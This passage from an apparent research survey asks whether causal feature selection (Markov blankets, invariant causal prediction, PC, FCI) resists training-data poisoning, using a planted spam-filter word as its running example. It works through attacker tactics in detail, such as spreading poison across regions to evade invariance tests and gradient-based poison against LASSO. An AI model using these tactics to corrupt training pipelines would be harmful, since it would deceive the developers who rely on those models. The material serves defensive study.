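Conditional tests need a lot of data because every additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups to compare. Fast-IAMB, a variant of IAMB, skips any test that would leave an average of fewer than five examples in each cell of the table of counts. Testing a word against the label given eight other words requires 1,024 cells. With 10,100 emails, the average is about ten per cell. Conditioning on a ninth word would bring the average below five, so the algorithm would have to stop after selecting nine words.

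This limit could keep W out by accident if nine genuine words had stronger associations with the label. But the attacker could send 400 emails instead of 100, which would raise W's initial score from 49 to about 305, not far below that of "prize". A filter that uses only nine words would also probably perform poorly. Other algorithms, such as HITON-MB, test each feature against smaller subsets, so they need less data but could also find weaker features like W.

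Tests for numerical features can also be unreliable. *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (Bhattacharyya, Wang et al., 2023) examined a fast test that can detect nonlinear relationships, using up to 100,000 examples and conditioning on up to 20 features. Under some settings, the test's false positive rate reached 81%, meaning that it reported an association in most cases where there was none. A selection method that relies on such a test could select many irrelevant features even when the data has not been poisoned.

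### Recording where each email came from

The developer could supply the missing confounder by recording the source of every email and including it in the tests. If the records separate the attacker's 100 emails from the original 10,000, W and the label are independent within each source, as the first section explained, so IAMB would leave W out. The developer would use the source only in these tests, not as an input to the filter.

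Records are rarely that precise. A mail provider might know only which of two regions an email came from. Suppose each region contributed half of the original mail, and all the poisoned emails came from region B. W and the label would still be associated within region B, so a conditional independence test would still select W.

However, the developer could run an invariance test, which checks whether W predicts the label in the same way in both regions. The result depends on how the attacker distributed the poison.

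| | Legitimate emails with W | Spam emails with W | Legitimate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poison in B: region A | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| All poison in B: region B | 125 | 25 | 83% |
| Poison split evenly: region A | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Poison split evenly: region B | 75 | 25 | 75% |

If all the poison is in region B, the difference between the two shares is far larger than chance would explain:

z = (0.833 − 0.5) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/150 + 1/50)) ≈ 4.7.

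The developer can drop W without knowing which region the attacker used. But if the attacker sends 50 emails to each region, the shares are identical and W passes. W also passes with an uneven split of 73 poisoned emails in one region and 27 in the other, because z is 1.9, below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

An attacker can send emails to two regions almost as easily as to one. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument also applies here, because a charity with a newsletter in both regions could produce exactly the same counts.

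### Invariant causal prediction

Most invariance-based methods test sets of features instead of single ones. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed an influential version that looks for the label's direct causes:

1. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test whether the label depends on those features in the same way in all sources.
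2. Select only the features that belong to every set that passes.

A cause should affect the label in the same way wherever the data comes from, as long as nobody interferes with the label itself, so the set of all direct causes should pass. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time. When the set passes, the method can't select anything outside it, because selected features must belong to every set that passes. The chance of selecting even one feature that isn't a direct cause is therefore at most 5%.

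Peters and colleagues checked this on simulated data that they hadn't poisoned, with 1,000 datasets for each of 100 settings. Their method kept its error rate within 5%, while every alternative they tried reached 40% or more in some settings.

The method has this guarantee, but it often selects too few features. With only one source, every set passes, including the empty set, so no feature belongs to all of them and the method selects nothing. The same happens in the example with two regions. If all the poison is in region B, legitimate mail makes up 50% of one region and 51% of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The empty set passes, so the method selects neither W nor any genuine feature. The method can find a cause only if that cause is more common in some sources than in others.

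Testing every set of features is also slow, since 30 features form more than a billion sets. In an experiment on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues used an ordinary statistical method to choose ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested only sets of up to three, which left 176 sets per gene. A planted feature would probably pass this preselection because it predicts the label.

### Two rules, two results

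To see what invariant causal prediction does with W, suppose the two regions differ in a genuine cause. Call a sender known if the recipient has signed up to receive mail from them. This plausibly affects whether a message counts as spam. Before the attack, the data looks like this:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from known senders | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| of which legitimate | 3,600 (90%) | 1,800 (90%) |
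| Emails from unknown senders | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| of which legitimate | 100 (10%) | 300 (10%) |

W occurs in 1% of the emails in every group. The attacker then sends 100 emails from unknown senders, 25 to region A and 75 to region B. All of them contain W and get the label "legitimate". In both regions, the legitimate share rises to 12.2% among all emails from unknown senders and to 74.3% among those that contain W.

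The empty set now fails, because about 74% of the mail is legitimate in region A and 43% in region B. W alone also fails, because the legitimate share of emails without W still differs between the regions. But the sender's status passes, both alone and together with W. The sender's status is the only feature in both passing sets, so invariant causal prediction selects it and leaves W out, even though the attacker spread the poison well enough for W to appear stable.

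Another selection rule gives the opposite result. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-source method that starts from the Markov blanket and picks the invariant set that best predicts the label. In this example, that set includes W. A model using both features would then give a message from an unknown sender a 10% chance of being legitimate without W and 74% with it.

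If the attacker sends all 100 emails to region B, the rule that excluded W selects nothing. Among unknown senders, the legitimate share is 10% in region A and 12.9% in region B (z = 2.4), so the sender's status fails the test at the 5% level. Adding W makes the difference larger, so no set passes. Peters and colleagues point out that their guarantee still holds here, since an empty selection contains no false causes, but a spam filter can't work without any features.

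To make invariant causal prediction select W, an attacker would have to attack the selection method itself, by making every feature set without W fail the invariance test while at least one set with W passes.

### Attackers can interfere with the label

The guarantee relies on the assumption that the label's relation to its causes is the same in every source. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) describes the original setting in similar terms, with unknown interventions on variables other than the label. Scientists can often ensure that this assumption holds. When Peters and colleagues looked for the causes of one yeast gene's activity, they left out the data from the experiment in which that gene had been deleted. A developer can't leave out poisoned emails in the same way without knowing which labels the attacker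 chose.

Peters and colleagues suggest a relaxed version for cases where someone may have interfered with the label in a few sources. If a developer has ten sources and believes an attacker controls at most two, a set of features passes if it is invariant across at least one group of eight. This would stop an attacker with one or two sources from making every set fail, but it adds many more tests because there are 45 possible groups of eight. It offers no such protection if the attacker has spread wrong labels across all ten sources.

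A related approach finds the Markov blanket separately in each source and then combines the results. In *Discovering Markov Blanket from Multiple interventional Datasets*, Yu, Liu and Li (2018) work out what the union and the intersection of those blankets contain. If nobody manipulates the label, and each of its direct effects is manipulated in at least one source, the intersection contains exactly the label's direct causes.

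This fails when someone sets the label in even one source. If an attacker assigned all the labels there at random, the true causes would no longer predict the label in that source, so they would drop out of that source's blanket and out of the intersection. The union would keep them as long as the labels in at least one source were untouched. But the union also admits any feature that an attacker successfully plants in a single source, while the intersection admits it only if it is in every source's blanket.

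These theorems assume that the data includes all common causes and that someone sets the label entirely independently of its causes. A hundred poisoned emails among 5,000 ordinary ones would distort the relation between the causes and the label without removing it, so the causes would probably stay in the Markov blanket. Yu and colleagues note that experimenters don't normally manipulate the variable they want to explain, which makes the result practical for science, but an attacker who changes labels does manipulate that variable.

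### Correct labels make W an effect

In a correct-label attack, the attacker may insert W into 100 existing legitimate emails without changing any labels. W then occurs in 150 of the 5,000 legitimate emails and 50 of the 5,000 spam emails, almost the same association as before. But the causal graph is different because the attacker uses the label to decide where to insert W, which makes W an effect of the label in the training data.

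The Markov blanket includes direct effects, so even an ideal algorithm with unlimited data, correct assumptions and no hidden confounder would select W. W has the same position in the causal graph as "prize", which appears in an email because the email is spam. Unlike W, "prize" will keep this relation after training, but nothing in a single training set shows that difference.

Provenance also helps less when the attacker edits emails than when they add them. Suppose the attacker controls a source with 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails, and inserts W into all the legitimate ones. W then predicts the label perfectly within that source, so conditioning on the source doesn't remove the association. The developer would need a record of which individual emails someone had edited. An invariance test could still detect that W predicts the label differently in different sources, but an attacker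 who can edit emails in all the sources could spread the changes evenly.

Some correct-label attacks work differently. If the attacker adds 100 harmless newsletters that mention W, the labels are correct, but the emails' origin is still a confounder. A defender whose records separate the newsletters from other mail would then find W independent of the label within each source.

Correct-label poisoning is especially hard for methods that look for the Markov blanket, but it fits the assumptions of invariant causal prediction, which keeps only direct causes. The attacker edits only the text, so the label's relation to its causes doesn't change, as the method's guarantee requires. In the example with known and unknown senders, the label depends on the sender's status in the same way however the attacker distributes the edits, so the method should exclude W at least 95% of the time. It would also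 discard genuine effects of the label, like "prize", which can reduce accuracy.

### Methods that allow hidden common causes

Some causal discovery methods, such as Fast Causal Inference (FCI), don't assume that the data includes every common cause. FCI can sometimes determine that two variables are correlated because of a hidden confounder and that neither causes the other. If it found this for W and the label, the developer could remove W.

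To do this, FCI needs other variables that reveal the directions of the arrows. For example, long emails might be more likely to contain W but no more likely to be spam. If length and the label become associated once W is known, FCI can infer that W doesn't cause the label. Similarly, the sender's status might affect the label but be unrelated to W. If status and W become associated once the label is known, FCI can infer that the label doesn't cause W. Since neither causes the other, W and the label must share a hidden common cause.

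The attacker's emails can easily invalidate this inference. If they all come from unknown senders, as in the example above, the sender's status and W are associated in the poisoned data, so we can no longer infer that the label doesn't cause W. The tests would also have little evidence, because only 200 emails contain W. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn more generally that causal discovery algorithms, including FCI, give ambiguous directions when the data lacks common causes.

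Even with a clear result, the developer might not know what to do. The sender's purpose may affect both whether an email is spam and whether it contains "prize". If the data doesn't record that purpose, "prize", like W, shares a hidden cause with the label, and a rule that removed every such feature would remove both. In the version where the attacker edits legitimate emails, FCI could at best conclude that W is an effect of the label.

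Other Markov blanket algorithms are designed for data with hidden common causes. Yu, Guo and colleagues describe one, M3B, but note that it is slow because it has to search exhaustively through its candidate features.

### Nobody appears to have tested this directly

No one appears to have planted a correlation in training data, run a Markov blanket algorithm or invariant causal prediction on it, and published whether the method selected the planted feature. The predictions above follow from the definitions and the arithmetic of small examples. With real data, the methods would also have to handle thousands of correlated features, unreliable statistical tests, and sources that differ for reasons other than poisoning.

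Moraffah and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers studying robustness against attacks have so far used causal feature selection mainly to explain why attacks on models work. They leave its role in building robust models to future work. The attacks they discuss alter inputs after training, so that future work would not necessarily deal with poisoning.

Research on backdoors and spurious correlations comes closer to the question but doesn't answer it. Liu and colleagues don't test a causal selection method on poisoned data, and the word scores used by He and colleagues measure how strong an association is, not what causes it. In the nearest direct test of feature selection, *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and Brown (2018) attacked three widely used methods, none of them causal.

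A first experiment should not be difficult, because the software already exists. Yu, Guo and colleagues released an open-source package with most of the main Markov blanket algorithms, and Peters and colleagues published software for invariant causal prediction. Researchers could plant a word in a public spam dataset, vary how many emails contain it and how those emails are divided among sources, and count how often each method selects the word.

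## Can an attacker poison the feature selection itself?

Researchers have poisoned two methods closely related to causal feature selection: ordinary feature selection in linear models, which relies only on correlations, and causal discovery, in which an algorithm learns a causal graph from data. Small amounts of poisoned data corrupted both, although none of the experiments tried to plant a trigger.

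### Selecting features with a penalty

Xiao and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. Each of these methods trains a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Training looks for the weights that minimize

average of ½(prediction − label)² + λ·Ω,

where Ω is the penalty and λ sets how much it counts. Only the penalty differs:

- LASSO adds up the absolute values of the weights, Ω = Σ|w|.
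- Ridge regression takes half the sum of their squares, Ω = ½Σw².
- The elastic net mixes the two, with a share ρ for the LASSO penalty and 1 − ρ for the ridge penalty.

Suppose a feature has variance 1, no correlation with the other features, and covariance c with the label. If c is positive, LASSO gives the feature a weight of c − λ, or zero if c is less than λ, and ridge regression gives it a weight of c/(1 + λ), which is never exactly zero. With λ = 0.1, two features with c = 0.3 and c = 0.08 get LASSO weights of 0.2 and 0, and ridge weights of 0.27 and 0.07. LASSO therefore selects features by itself, while a developer using ridge regression has to rank the features by weight and keep the top ones. Neither method distinguishes features that cause the label from features that only share a cause with it.

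An attacker might want feature selection to pick a feature that is easy to change later, such as the word W. Xiao and colleagues also mention the opposite goal of keeping a spam filter from selecting words that the attacker's own emails often contain. Their experiments tested a cruder goal, which was to make the selected features as bad as possible.

### Poisoning a detector of malicious PDFs

The models had to recognize PDF files that carry malicious code. Each of the 114 features was the number of times a particular keyword occurred in the file's structure, capped at 20. Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files. In each of five runs, they trained the models on 300 files and tested them on 5,000 others.

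The attacker tries to maximize the same quantity that the developer minimizes, but measures the error only on clean files. The attack shapes the poisoned files by gradient ascent:

1. Start with a set of poisoned files whose labels stay fixed, and train the model on them together with clean files.
2. Pick one poisoned file and calculate how a small change in each of its features would alter the trained weights, and through them the attacker's objective.
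3. Change the file in the direction that raises the objective fastest, while keeping the keyword counts within the allowed range.
4. Do the same for the next file, retraining each time, and go round again until the objective stops rising.

The second step is difficult because the weights come from training, and retraining the model for every possible change would take far too long. Xiao and colleagues use the fact that at the best weights, the slope of the average error cancels the slope of the penalty. Requiring this to stay true when the poisoned file changes slightly gives a system of linear equations, which they can solve to find how much each weight changes.

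Adding 75 poisoned files to the 300 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 20%, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to about 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. A simpler attack, which copied random training files and flipped their labels, did much less damage. Poison designed on a separate set of 300 files worked about as well as poison designed on the real training data, so the attacker didn't need access to that data.

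### Selected features that were no better than random

To see what happened to the selection itself, Xiao and colleagues compared the top features before and after poisoning. Two sets can share features by luck, so they used Kuncheva's stability index, which corrects for this. If there are d features in total and the two sets contain k features each, of which r are in both, the index is

I = (r·d − k²) / (k·(d − k)).

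Two random sets of 30 features drawn from the same 114 share, on average, 30²/114, or about 7.9 features. If the sets share 8 features, the index is (912 − 900)/2,520, which is almost 0. If they share 25, it is (2,850 − 900)/2,520, or 0.77, and if they are identical, it is 1.

LASSO's index fell to nearly zero at a poisoning rate below 5% (at most 15 poisoned files). At that point, the features it selected overlapped with its original selection little more than a random selection would. The elastic net's index fell almost as quickly, and ridge regression was the most robust.

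Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but their experiment shows only that an attacker can scramble the selection, not that an attacker can get a particular keyword selected. A low index may also exaggerate the damage, because two different sets of keywords can be equally useful if the keywords tend to occur together. The training set of 300 files is small for 114 features, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how the result depends on that ratio.

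LASSO was probably the most fragile because it concentrates the weight on few features. Its cutoff also turns a small change in correlation into a change in the selection. If poison raises c from 0.08 to 0.12 in the earlier example, LASSO goes from excluding the feature to selecting it, while the ridge weight only rises from 0.07 to 0.11. Xiao and colleagues don't dispute the common recommendation to use sparse selection as protection against noise, but an attacker pushes all the correlations in a chosen direction, while random noise pushes them in all directions. Markov blanket algorithms also choose small sets of features with a hard cutoff, so they may share this weakness, though the experiment didn't include them.

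Xiao and colleagues suggest robust regression as a possible remedy, but *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* gives reason to doubt it, at least for ridge regression. When the attacker accepted doing less damage in order to be less conspicuous, the published defences failed, and some defended models did worse than a model with no defence. Most of these defences also require the poisoning rate, which a developer rarely knows. The paper proposes rejecting training points according to how uncertain a model's predictions are, and reports that this improves on the earlier defences when there are many inconspicuous poisoned points. The attacks aimed to increase prediction error, so it is unclear how any of these defences would affect feature selection.

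### Does it help to keep the training data secret?

Poison designed on substitute files worked well against the PDF detector, but keeping the training data secret can matter a great deal when an attacker wants to add a false feature with as little poison as possible. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compared two attackers on LASSO, a data-aware attacker who sees the training examples before choosing the poison and a data-oblivious attacker who knows only the distribution those examples come from.

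In their attack, each poisoned example has the value 1 for the targeted feature, 0 for every other feature, and the label 1. The number of examples the attacker needs depends on the feature's value times the model's remaining error, summed over the training examples. In the version of LASSO that Deng and colleagues use, a feature stays out of the model as long as this sum is no larger than λ. Each poisoned example adds exactly 1 to the sum, so if it starts at s, the attacker needs more than λ − s poisoned examples.

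Suppose λ is 50 and there are 10,000 irrelevant features, whose sums vary by chance around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The largest sum will typically be about 38. A data-aware attacker can find that feature and get it selected with 13 examples. A data-oblivious attacker who picks a feature at random has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with 13 examples, and needs about 50 for an even chance.

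Deng and colleagues proved that this gap can be arbitrarily wide. For any number of poisoned examples and any two success rates, say 1% and 99%, there is a problem with normally distributed data in which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time, but a data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99%. Without an attack, LASSO finds the right features in that problem with high probability.

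They also ran the attack on simulated data with 300 examples and 500,000 features, and on real datasets, including gene measurements from 187 smokers with and without lung cancer. On the smokers' data, even an attacker who saw half of the examples couldn't identify the most vulnerable feature. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, seeing a smaller share of the examples was enough to help the attacker.

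Deng and colleagues suggest that developers could benefit from keeping training data secret. Secrecy would help against an attacker who would accept any false feature, but much less against one who wants to plant a particular trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, its sum is 0 no matter which examples the developer drew. The attacker then needs just over λ poisoned examples, and seeing the data wouldn't reduce that number.

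### Adding and removing links in a causal graph

The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, relies on the same kind of conditional independence test as the Markov blanket algorithm IAMB. PC links two variables unless it finds a set of other variables that makes them independent, then works out the direction of each link where it can.

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks*, Alsuwat and colleagues (2019) poisoned PC's input, which was simulated from the Chest Clinic network, a small artificial model often used for testing. The network describes patients by eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether they smoke, have bronchitis or have recently visited Asia. The experiment used 20,000 simulated patients, and an earlier one by the same group used 10,000. In both, the attacker knew the data and the algorithm.

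| Change to the learned graph | Poisoned records, 10,000 patients | Poisoned records, 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Link smoking and breathlessness | 74 added | 67 added |
| Link smoking and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 40 added | 21 added |
| Link bronchitis and lung cancer | 13 added | 7 added |
| Link tuberculosis and lung cancer | 8 added | 4 added |
| Link a visit to Asia and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 3 added | 7 added |
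| Remove the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 changed | 3 changed |

All of these are less than 1% of the data. The last link was easy to remove because few records support it. In the standard version of the network, 1% of patients have visited Asia and 5% of those have tuberculosis, so a sample of 10,000 contains only about five patients with both.

The link between bronchitis and lung cancer is the most relevant to feature selection. In the true network, smoking causes both diseases, and the two are independent given whether the patient smokes. Adding thirteen records was enough to make PC link them directly. If lung cancer were the label, bronchitis would then be in its Markov blanket, regardless of the link's direction. A developer who used this graph to choose features would select bronchitis, even though the data included smoking, the confounder.

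The number of records needed also depended on which patients they described. The 74 records that linked smoking and breathlessness all described breathless smokers. Creating the same link took 272 records of breathless non-smokers, or 1,701 records of patients who neither smoked nor were breathless.

In a more ambitious attack on the 10,000-patient dataset, the group tried to make the graph show that smoking causes breathlessness but not lung cancer. They removed the link from smoking to lung cancer by changing 114 records. They created a link between smoking and breathlessness by adding 74 records, but it pointed the wrong way, from breathlessness to smoking.

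These tests used only one small network, and even from clean data, PC learned a graph that differed from the true one. The experiments also didn't include training a classifier on the selected features, so they don't measure attack success rates.

Alsuwat and colleagues also proposed a defence for developers who start with trusted data and receive new data in batches. Its first check sets a batch aside if adding it changes the learned graph. An attacker can evade this check by spreading the poison over several batches. In some experiments, the batch that finally changed the graph contained no poison, so the check would have set aside only clean data.

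The second check therefore looks at individual records and flags combinations that the trusted graph makes unlikely. For two facts a and b, it calculates

log₂( P(a)·P(b) / P(a and b) )

and flags the record if the result is positive, meaning that a and b occur together less often than they would by chance. This check caught the slow attacks in the experiments. It would probably miss W, though. In the original mail, W occurs in 1% of emails, half of all emails are legitimate, and 0.5% are legitimate and contain W. The result is log₂(0.005/0.005) = 0, so a legitimate email with W doesn't conflict with anything the developer knew before.

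### Hiding or rescaling true data

An attacker may be unable to add or alter records, for instance because sensors sign their measurements cryptographically. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, showed that an attacker who supplies the data can still mislead causal discovery by leaving entries out.

Suppose 400 of 500 smokers have a disease, compared with 100 of 500 non-smokers. The supplier hides three quarters of the sick smokers and three quarters of the healthy non-smokers. This leaves 100 people in each of the four groups, so the disease looks unrelated to smoking, although every remaining record is true. In general, the supplier chooses the distribution the developer should see, then shows each record with a probability proportional to how common its values are in that distribution compared with the real one. This works if the developer makes the common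 assumption that the hidden values don't affect which entries are missing.

Koyuncu and colleagues tried to remove one link from each of three graphs. In the graph with three variables, they hid 27% of the entries and succeeded every time against every learning method they tried. Hiding the same amount at random never worked. On 853 real measurements of signalling molecules in cells, they hid 13.9% of the entries and succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the method. For a version of PC designed for missing data, the 100% rate overstates the attack's effect, because that method lost the link just as reliably when the entries were hidden at random.

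The attack was less effective on a graph with six variables. It removed the link in every trial against one family of methods, but in at most 5% of trials against two versions of PC. It also left 70% of the rows with no value for either targeted variable, which a developer would surely notice.

These attacks removed links, but withholding data can also plant one. If a supplier of the original spam data withheld 40 of the 50 spam emails that contain W, the word's presence would multiply the odds that a message is legitimate by about 5. That is a stronger effect than the attacker in the first section achieved by adding 100 emails.

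A change of units can mislead some causal discovery methods. NOTEARS, a popular method, searches for the graph whose linear equations predict the variables with the smallest squared error. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) describes how, as a result, the method draws the arrow between two linearly related variables from the one with less variance to the one with more. Switching from meters to centimeters multiplies a variance by 10,000, which can reverse the arrow. On simulated data with three variables, all of the paper's attacks succeeded when the attacker could rescale every variable.

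Rescaling can't make unrelated variables dependent, so an attacker couldn't plant W by rescaling alone. But rescaling could make an effect of the label look like a cause, and a developer who used NOTEARS to keep only direct causes would then keep that effect too. Keeping only direct causes would otherwise be a good way to exclude features that an attacker had planted in correctly labeled emails. However, the attacker would have to rescale a feature throughout the dataset, and the developer could undo this by standardizing all the variables.

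### Robust causal discovery

Statisticians have developed causal discovery methods that tolerate bad data, mostly to handle measurement errors and outliers. One approach replaces each value with its rank, so an extreme value counts only as the largest or smallest. *PC algorithm for Gaussian copula graphical models* (2012) reports that a rank-based version of the PC algorithm did about as well as the ordinary one on clean, normally distributed data, and better than an earlier robust version on contaminated data. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) reports that this earlier kind of robust version helped with severe outliers in a simulation with 10% contamination.

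This protection has limits even against accidental errors. *Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024) tested robust estimates on 200 random systems of five variables. They were clearly better than the standard estimate up to 10% contamination, but at 20% and above, both had a relative error above one.

Using ranks would not help against W. A word is either present or absent, and replacing 0 and 1 with their ranks leaves the correlation with the label unchanged. More generally, the poisoned emails aren't outliers, because each is an ordinary message containing an ordinary word.

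*Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (2016) considers a stronger attacker, who inspects the data and then adds bad examples and deletes good ones. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) provides a faster algorithm. Both papers assume that the developer already knows the causal graph and only has to estimate the probabilities, but in feature selection the graph is unknown.

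*Distributionally Robust Skeleton Learning of Discrete Bayesian Networks* (Li and Ziebart, 2023) presents a method for learning which variables are linked. The method minimizes the worst error over all distributions within a certain distance of the data, which is closely related to adding a penalty to an ordinary regression. For email, a strong enough penalty should exclude W, but it would also exclude genuine words with equally weak associations.

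### How much poison would a causal method tolerate?

IAMB and PC use independence tests to select features, and an attacker needs to add only 22 legitimate emails with W to the original 10,000 to make W's association significant at the 5% level. If IAMB has already selected "prize", the number rises to 28. With ten times as much mail and ten times as many ordinary uses of W, the attacker would need about 65 emails for the first test. The required number grows roughly with the square root of the dataset's size, so the required poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows.

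At 22 emails, W multiplies the odds that a message is legitimate by only 1.4, compared with 2.9 at 100 emails. An attacker who sends enough emails to make W useful has therefore sent more than enough for these algorithms to select it, and wouldn't need to attack the selection step separately. With invariant causal prediction, however, the attacker may have to make every feature set without W fail the invariance test. None of the experiments above included such an attack.

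A defender can use the same calculation to find how many records a conclusion depends on. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) does this for studies that estimate a treatment's effect from existing records. The standard estimator it examines gives extra weight to people who received a treatment that is unusual for their type. If people of one type get the treatment 2% of the time, each treated person of that type has a weight of 50. If one such person's outcome is 2 points lower than predicted, that record alone lowers an estimate based on 1,000 records by about 0.1 points.

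The audit starts with a list of plausible records that an attacker might add, and with limits on how many can come from each contributor and site. It ranks the records by how far they would move the estimate, then accepts them in order, skipping any that would exceed a limit. If each contributor belongs to only one site, this finds the worst possible attack of each size, as long as the developer doesn't refit the underlying models. In Kim's example, where the true effect is 0.5, the estimate became negative after two added records when the models were held fixed, and after four when the whole analysis was rerun.

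A similar audit for feature selection could count how many emails a developer would have to delete before a word stopped being significant. In the poisoned data, it takes 79 deletions for W and 369 for "prize". A developer who was confident that no attacker had sent more than 100 emails could drop every word that needed 100 deletions or fewer. This would remove W and keep "prize", but it would also remove genuine words that are uncommon. If the attacker had sent 400 emails, W would need 379 deletions, so it would look slightly more trustworthy than "prize".

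If the developer had records of where each email came from, they could count sources instead of emails. A word would then have to remain significant after any two or three sources were removed, so an attacker who sent many emails from one account would fail. An attacker might still succeed by using many accounts, or if their emails were recorded as coming from other people.

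## What does a model lose by using only causal features?

A rule that keeps only the label's direct causes can exclude a planted word even when every label is correct, but it also discards genuine clues like "prize", which are effects of the label. On 16 prediction tasks, models that used only causal features were generally less accurate than models that used all available features, even on data from new places or groups. But none of those tasks involved an attacker, who can make non-causal features far more misleading than they usually are.

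### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) pointed out that prediction can run in either causal direction. In causal prediction the features are causes of the label, as when an insurer predicts lung cancer from smoking. In anti-causal prediction they are effects of it, as when a doctor infers lung cancer from a cough. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) expresses the difference in two formulas:

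- Causal: label = f(features, noise)
- Anti-causal: features = f(label, noise)

The direction of causation matters when the population changes. If more people take up smoking, a smoker's risk of cancer stays the same, because the mechanism that links the two hasn't changed. But cancer becomes more common, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of it.

Diagnosis from symptoms is anti-causal, and so is much spam filtering, since the sender's purpose shapes the wording. Malware detection can use both causes and effects of the label. The code that does the damage makes a file malicious, so it is reasonable to call that code a cause. If the author has also scrambled the file to hide the code from scanners, the scrambling is an effect.

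### Direct causes against the full Markov blanket

The lung cancer example from the section on selection algorithms gives a small causal graph:

smoking → lung cancer → cough ← allergy

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 4,000 smoke. Cancer affects 30% of the smokers and 10% of the others, or 1,800 people in all. One patient in five has an allergy, regardless of smoking or cancer. Of the patients with cancer, 90% cough. Among the rest, coughing affects 80% of those with an allergy and 5% of those without one. The best possible yes-or-no predictions are as follows.

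| Features | Accuracy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking (the only direct cause) | 82.0% | 0 of 1,800 |
| Smoking and cough | 87.2% | 1,080 |
| Smoking, cough and allergy (the Markov blanket) | 91.7% | 1,296 |

The model that uses only the direct cause, smoking, diagnoses no one with cancer because even among smokers, 70% don't have it. It can still rank patients by risk. The model that uses the full Markov blanket diagnoses cancer in everyone who coughs and has no allergy, whether or not they smoke.

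The model that uses the Markov blanket is also more vulnerable to changes in how often patients cough. If a winter virus made 20% of the healthy patients without an allergy cough, instead of 5%, the model would lose its advantage over the one that uses only smoking. If everyone coughed, its accuracy would fall to 31%, while the smoking-only model would stay at 82%.

A developer who wants to use only the direct causes must also identify them. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Causal Representations for Robust Domain Adaptation* that Markov blanket algorithms based on independence tests can't tell direct causes from direct effects. Algorithms that score possible graphs can, but they may need far more computation.

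### Sixteen tasks without an attacker

The most extensive test of causal features comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as regions of the US, schools or types of health insurance. They trained models in some domains and tested them both there and in an unseen domain.

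Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for some hospital data, the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those with a plausible effect on the label or with effects in both directions. For diabetes, only 4 of 25 features were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They classed current smoking as arguably causal, because a diagnosis might persuade someone to quit, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, because diabetes makes it more likely.

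In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the best accuracy, within statistical error, in both the old and the new domains. In seven tasks, models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label, like the smoking model above. Accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all the features in seven tasks. It dropped clearly less with only causal features in just one task, predicting hospital deaths, because that model always predicted the most common label.

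*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives average accuracies for a subset of these tasks and sorts the features in the same way. The figures below are for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Features | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Using the strict set lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points in the training domains and 7 in new ones, but using the wider set lowers it by less than half a point in either. In new domains, a standard neural network did slightly better with the wider set (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). This is encouraging for a defender, because a planted feature with no plausible effect on the label would be left out of both sets, and poisoned data can't change the outside knowledge used to sort the features. However,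 sorting 25 survey questions by hand is much easier than sorting every word in a collection of emails.

Causal discovery algorithms were a poor substitute for this knowledge. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only 1 of the 6 tasks on which Nastl and Hardt could run it, and the PC algorithm did so in 4 of 14. For diabetes, PC chose high blood pressure as a cause, though it is an effect of the disease.

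Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each of 14 tasks. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, had any sets that beat the full set. All of those sets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is clearly a cause, but its distribution differed greatly between schools.

### Why the extra features helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tasks didn't satisfy the assumptions of the causal theory. In three tasks where causal features had done especially badly, they found that many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues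 concluded that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged some causes or lacked data on important confounders.

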